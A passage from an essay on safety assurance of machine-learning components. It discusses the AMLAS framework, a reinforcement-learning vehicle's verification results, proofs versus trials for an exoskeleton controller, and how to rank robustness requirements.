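AMLAS also begins with harm. Its six stages cover the component's scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. The hazard is that the car misses a sign and enters a junction at speed.

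They start from the number of missed signs that would be acceptable per 1,000 miles, for example by comparing the car with a careful human driver. They then consider how many signs the car will pass, how many camera frames it will capture of each, and how far away it must begin to brake. From these they derive a requirement that the network detect a stop sign in its correct location in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres. The network must also maintain its performance across stated levels of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.

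AMLAS always calls for both performance and robustness requirements. Paterson and colleagues use "robustness" to mean that a model performs well on inputs that differ from its training data but resemble those data. This definition covers only the distribution-shift sense. A stability margin for an exoskeleton would have to come from the analysis of the whole system, which AMLAS takes as its starting point. Both versions of the AMLAS guidance focus mainly on supervised learning.

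AMLAS demands far more documentation than the five questions do. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians, reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. The five questions yield a design order and a draft claim, but not a case for putting the machine into use. They fit best before AMLAS's first stage, in which the team decides what to require of the learned component. The fallback comes up again at AMLAS's last stage, because a system that detects a violation of its safety requirements may have to switch to another component or mode.

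In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS to controllers that learn by trial and error. They argue that engineers should judge such a controller on whole sequences of actions, because it is hard to label a single action as safe. Their example is a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or lingering in unsafe zones. The developers tested it in 1,000 random trials. A verification team then ran 500 random trials and another 250 that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also used model checking, which computes exact probabilities for a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle.

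| | Requirement | Developers' trials | Random verification trials | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed every check except the trials near the obstacle, where it missed two of the three requirements. The averages over random starts had hidden this weakness in the most dangerous starting positions. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise the team to revisit its plans for training and testing.

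The passes are also uncertain. With 1,000 trials, a success rate of 60.2 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 57 to 63 percent, so the true rate may be below 60. The 57.6 percent result could also have fallen short by chance. The limit on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the tests report an average. If a fifth of missions spent 80 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent none, the average would be 16, but that fifth would far exceed the limit.

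### Proofs against trials

One argument for proof is the number of trials needed without it. The National Academies note that current techniques for safety-critical software can achieve failure rates below 10⁻⁹ in critical subsystems, whereas a 5 percent error rate counts as excellent on a well-known image recognition test. If the first figure is a rate per hour, demonstrating it by trials would take 3 billion hours without a failure, a thousand times as long as for a factory robot's safety functions. A proof can also cover every leg stiffness in a range, including values that no trial tested.

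Retraining strengthens this argument. A retrained network is a new controller, so strictly speaking, the count of successful trials restarts at zero. A proof that relies only on a limit imposed from outside the network, such as an energy budget, still holds after retraining.

Those who favour trials reply that a proof applies only to a model, which may not match how patients walk. AMLAS itself requires developers to show that the formal model is valid. In that guidance, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a proof that a network's output for one image stays the same if pixel values change by less than 0.06. This does little to show how well the network performs in rain. Paterson and colleagues add that such methods can't yet handle networks of the size many industrial applications use.

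The simulated vehicle shows how a formal result can have the same limits as trials. The verification team estimated the probabilities in its mathematical model from 5,000 simulated runs. The model tracks the vehicle's remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and unsafe zones, but not its heading. Model checking gave exact answers about this model, and they agreed with the random trials, but only the trials near the obstacle exposed the weakness.

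Trials include effects that nobody thought to model, such as a strap that slips when the patient sweats. But random trials rarely reach the worst conditions. Paterson and colleagues therefore recommend that verification data over-represent difficult but realistic cases. This helps find faults, but the failure rate in such a test no longer estimates the rate in ordinary use.

For the exoskeleton, the most useful trials may be those that test the proof's assumptions. Suppose the proof covers every leg stiffness up to K_max. A therapist can measure a patient's leg stiffness in minutes, without risking a fall. If none of 300 randomly chosen patients exceeds K_max, we can be 95 percent confident that at most about 1 percent of such patients do. For patients within the limit, the proof covers the whole range of pushes in the claim, which 300 successful walks could not. The measurements must include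 fast stretches that trigger reflexes, because a leg may be much stiffer in a spasm than when relaxed. The rest of the leg model needs checking too.

### Should any sense rank below another?

A safety engineer might object to ranking the meanings at all. An exoskeleton that never oscillates but bends a knee too far still injures its wearer, and one that is stable and gentle but never lifts the foot is useless. Ranking a property third also gives a team under deadline pressure an excuse to neglect it. AMLAS partly supports this objection, since it requires both performance and robustness in every case and ranks neither above the other.

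The reply is that a ranking decides where to spend effort once every property has reached its minimum. Suppose the exoskeleton must tolerate a doubling of leg stiffness, stay 5 degrees inside each joint's range and clear the floor on 90 percent of steps. Three invented controllers are available:

| Controller | Tolerated rise in leg stiffness | Joint margin | Steps that clear the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
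| A | 4 times | 1° | 97% |
| B | 3 times | 6° | 93% |
| C | 2.2 times | 8° | 98% |

A team that looked only at the top priority would choose A, which could injure a knee. The minimums rule out A, and B ranks above C. With the overhead harness, the joint margin comes first, so the same team would choose C.

This reply holds only if the minimums are sound. If the team sets the joint margin at 1 degree to keep A eligible, it has used the ranking to waive a requirement after all. The National Academies hold that defining tolerable risk takes dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public, which is a reason not to let the developers set the minimums alone. If no controller meets all the minimums, the team has to change the application, such as by adding the harness or admitting fewer patients.
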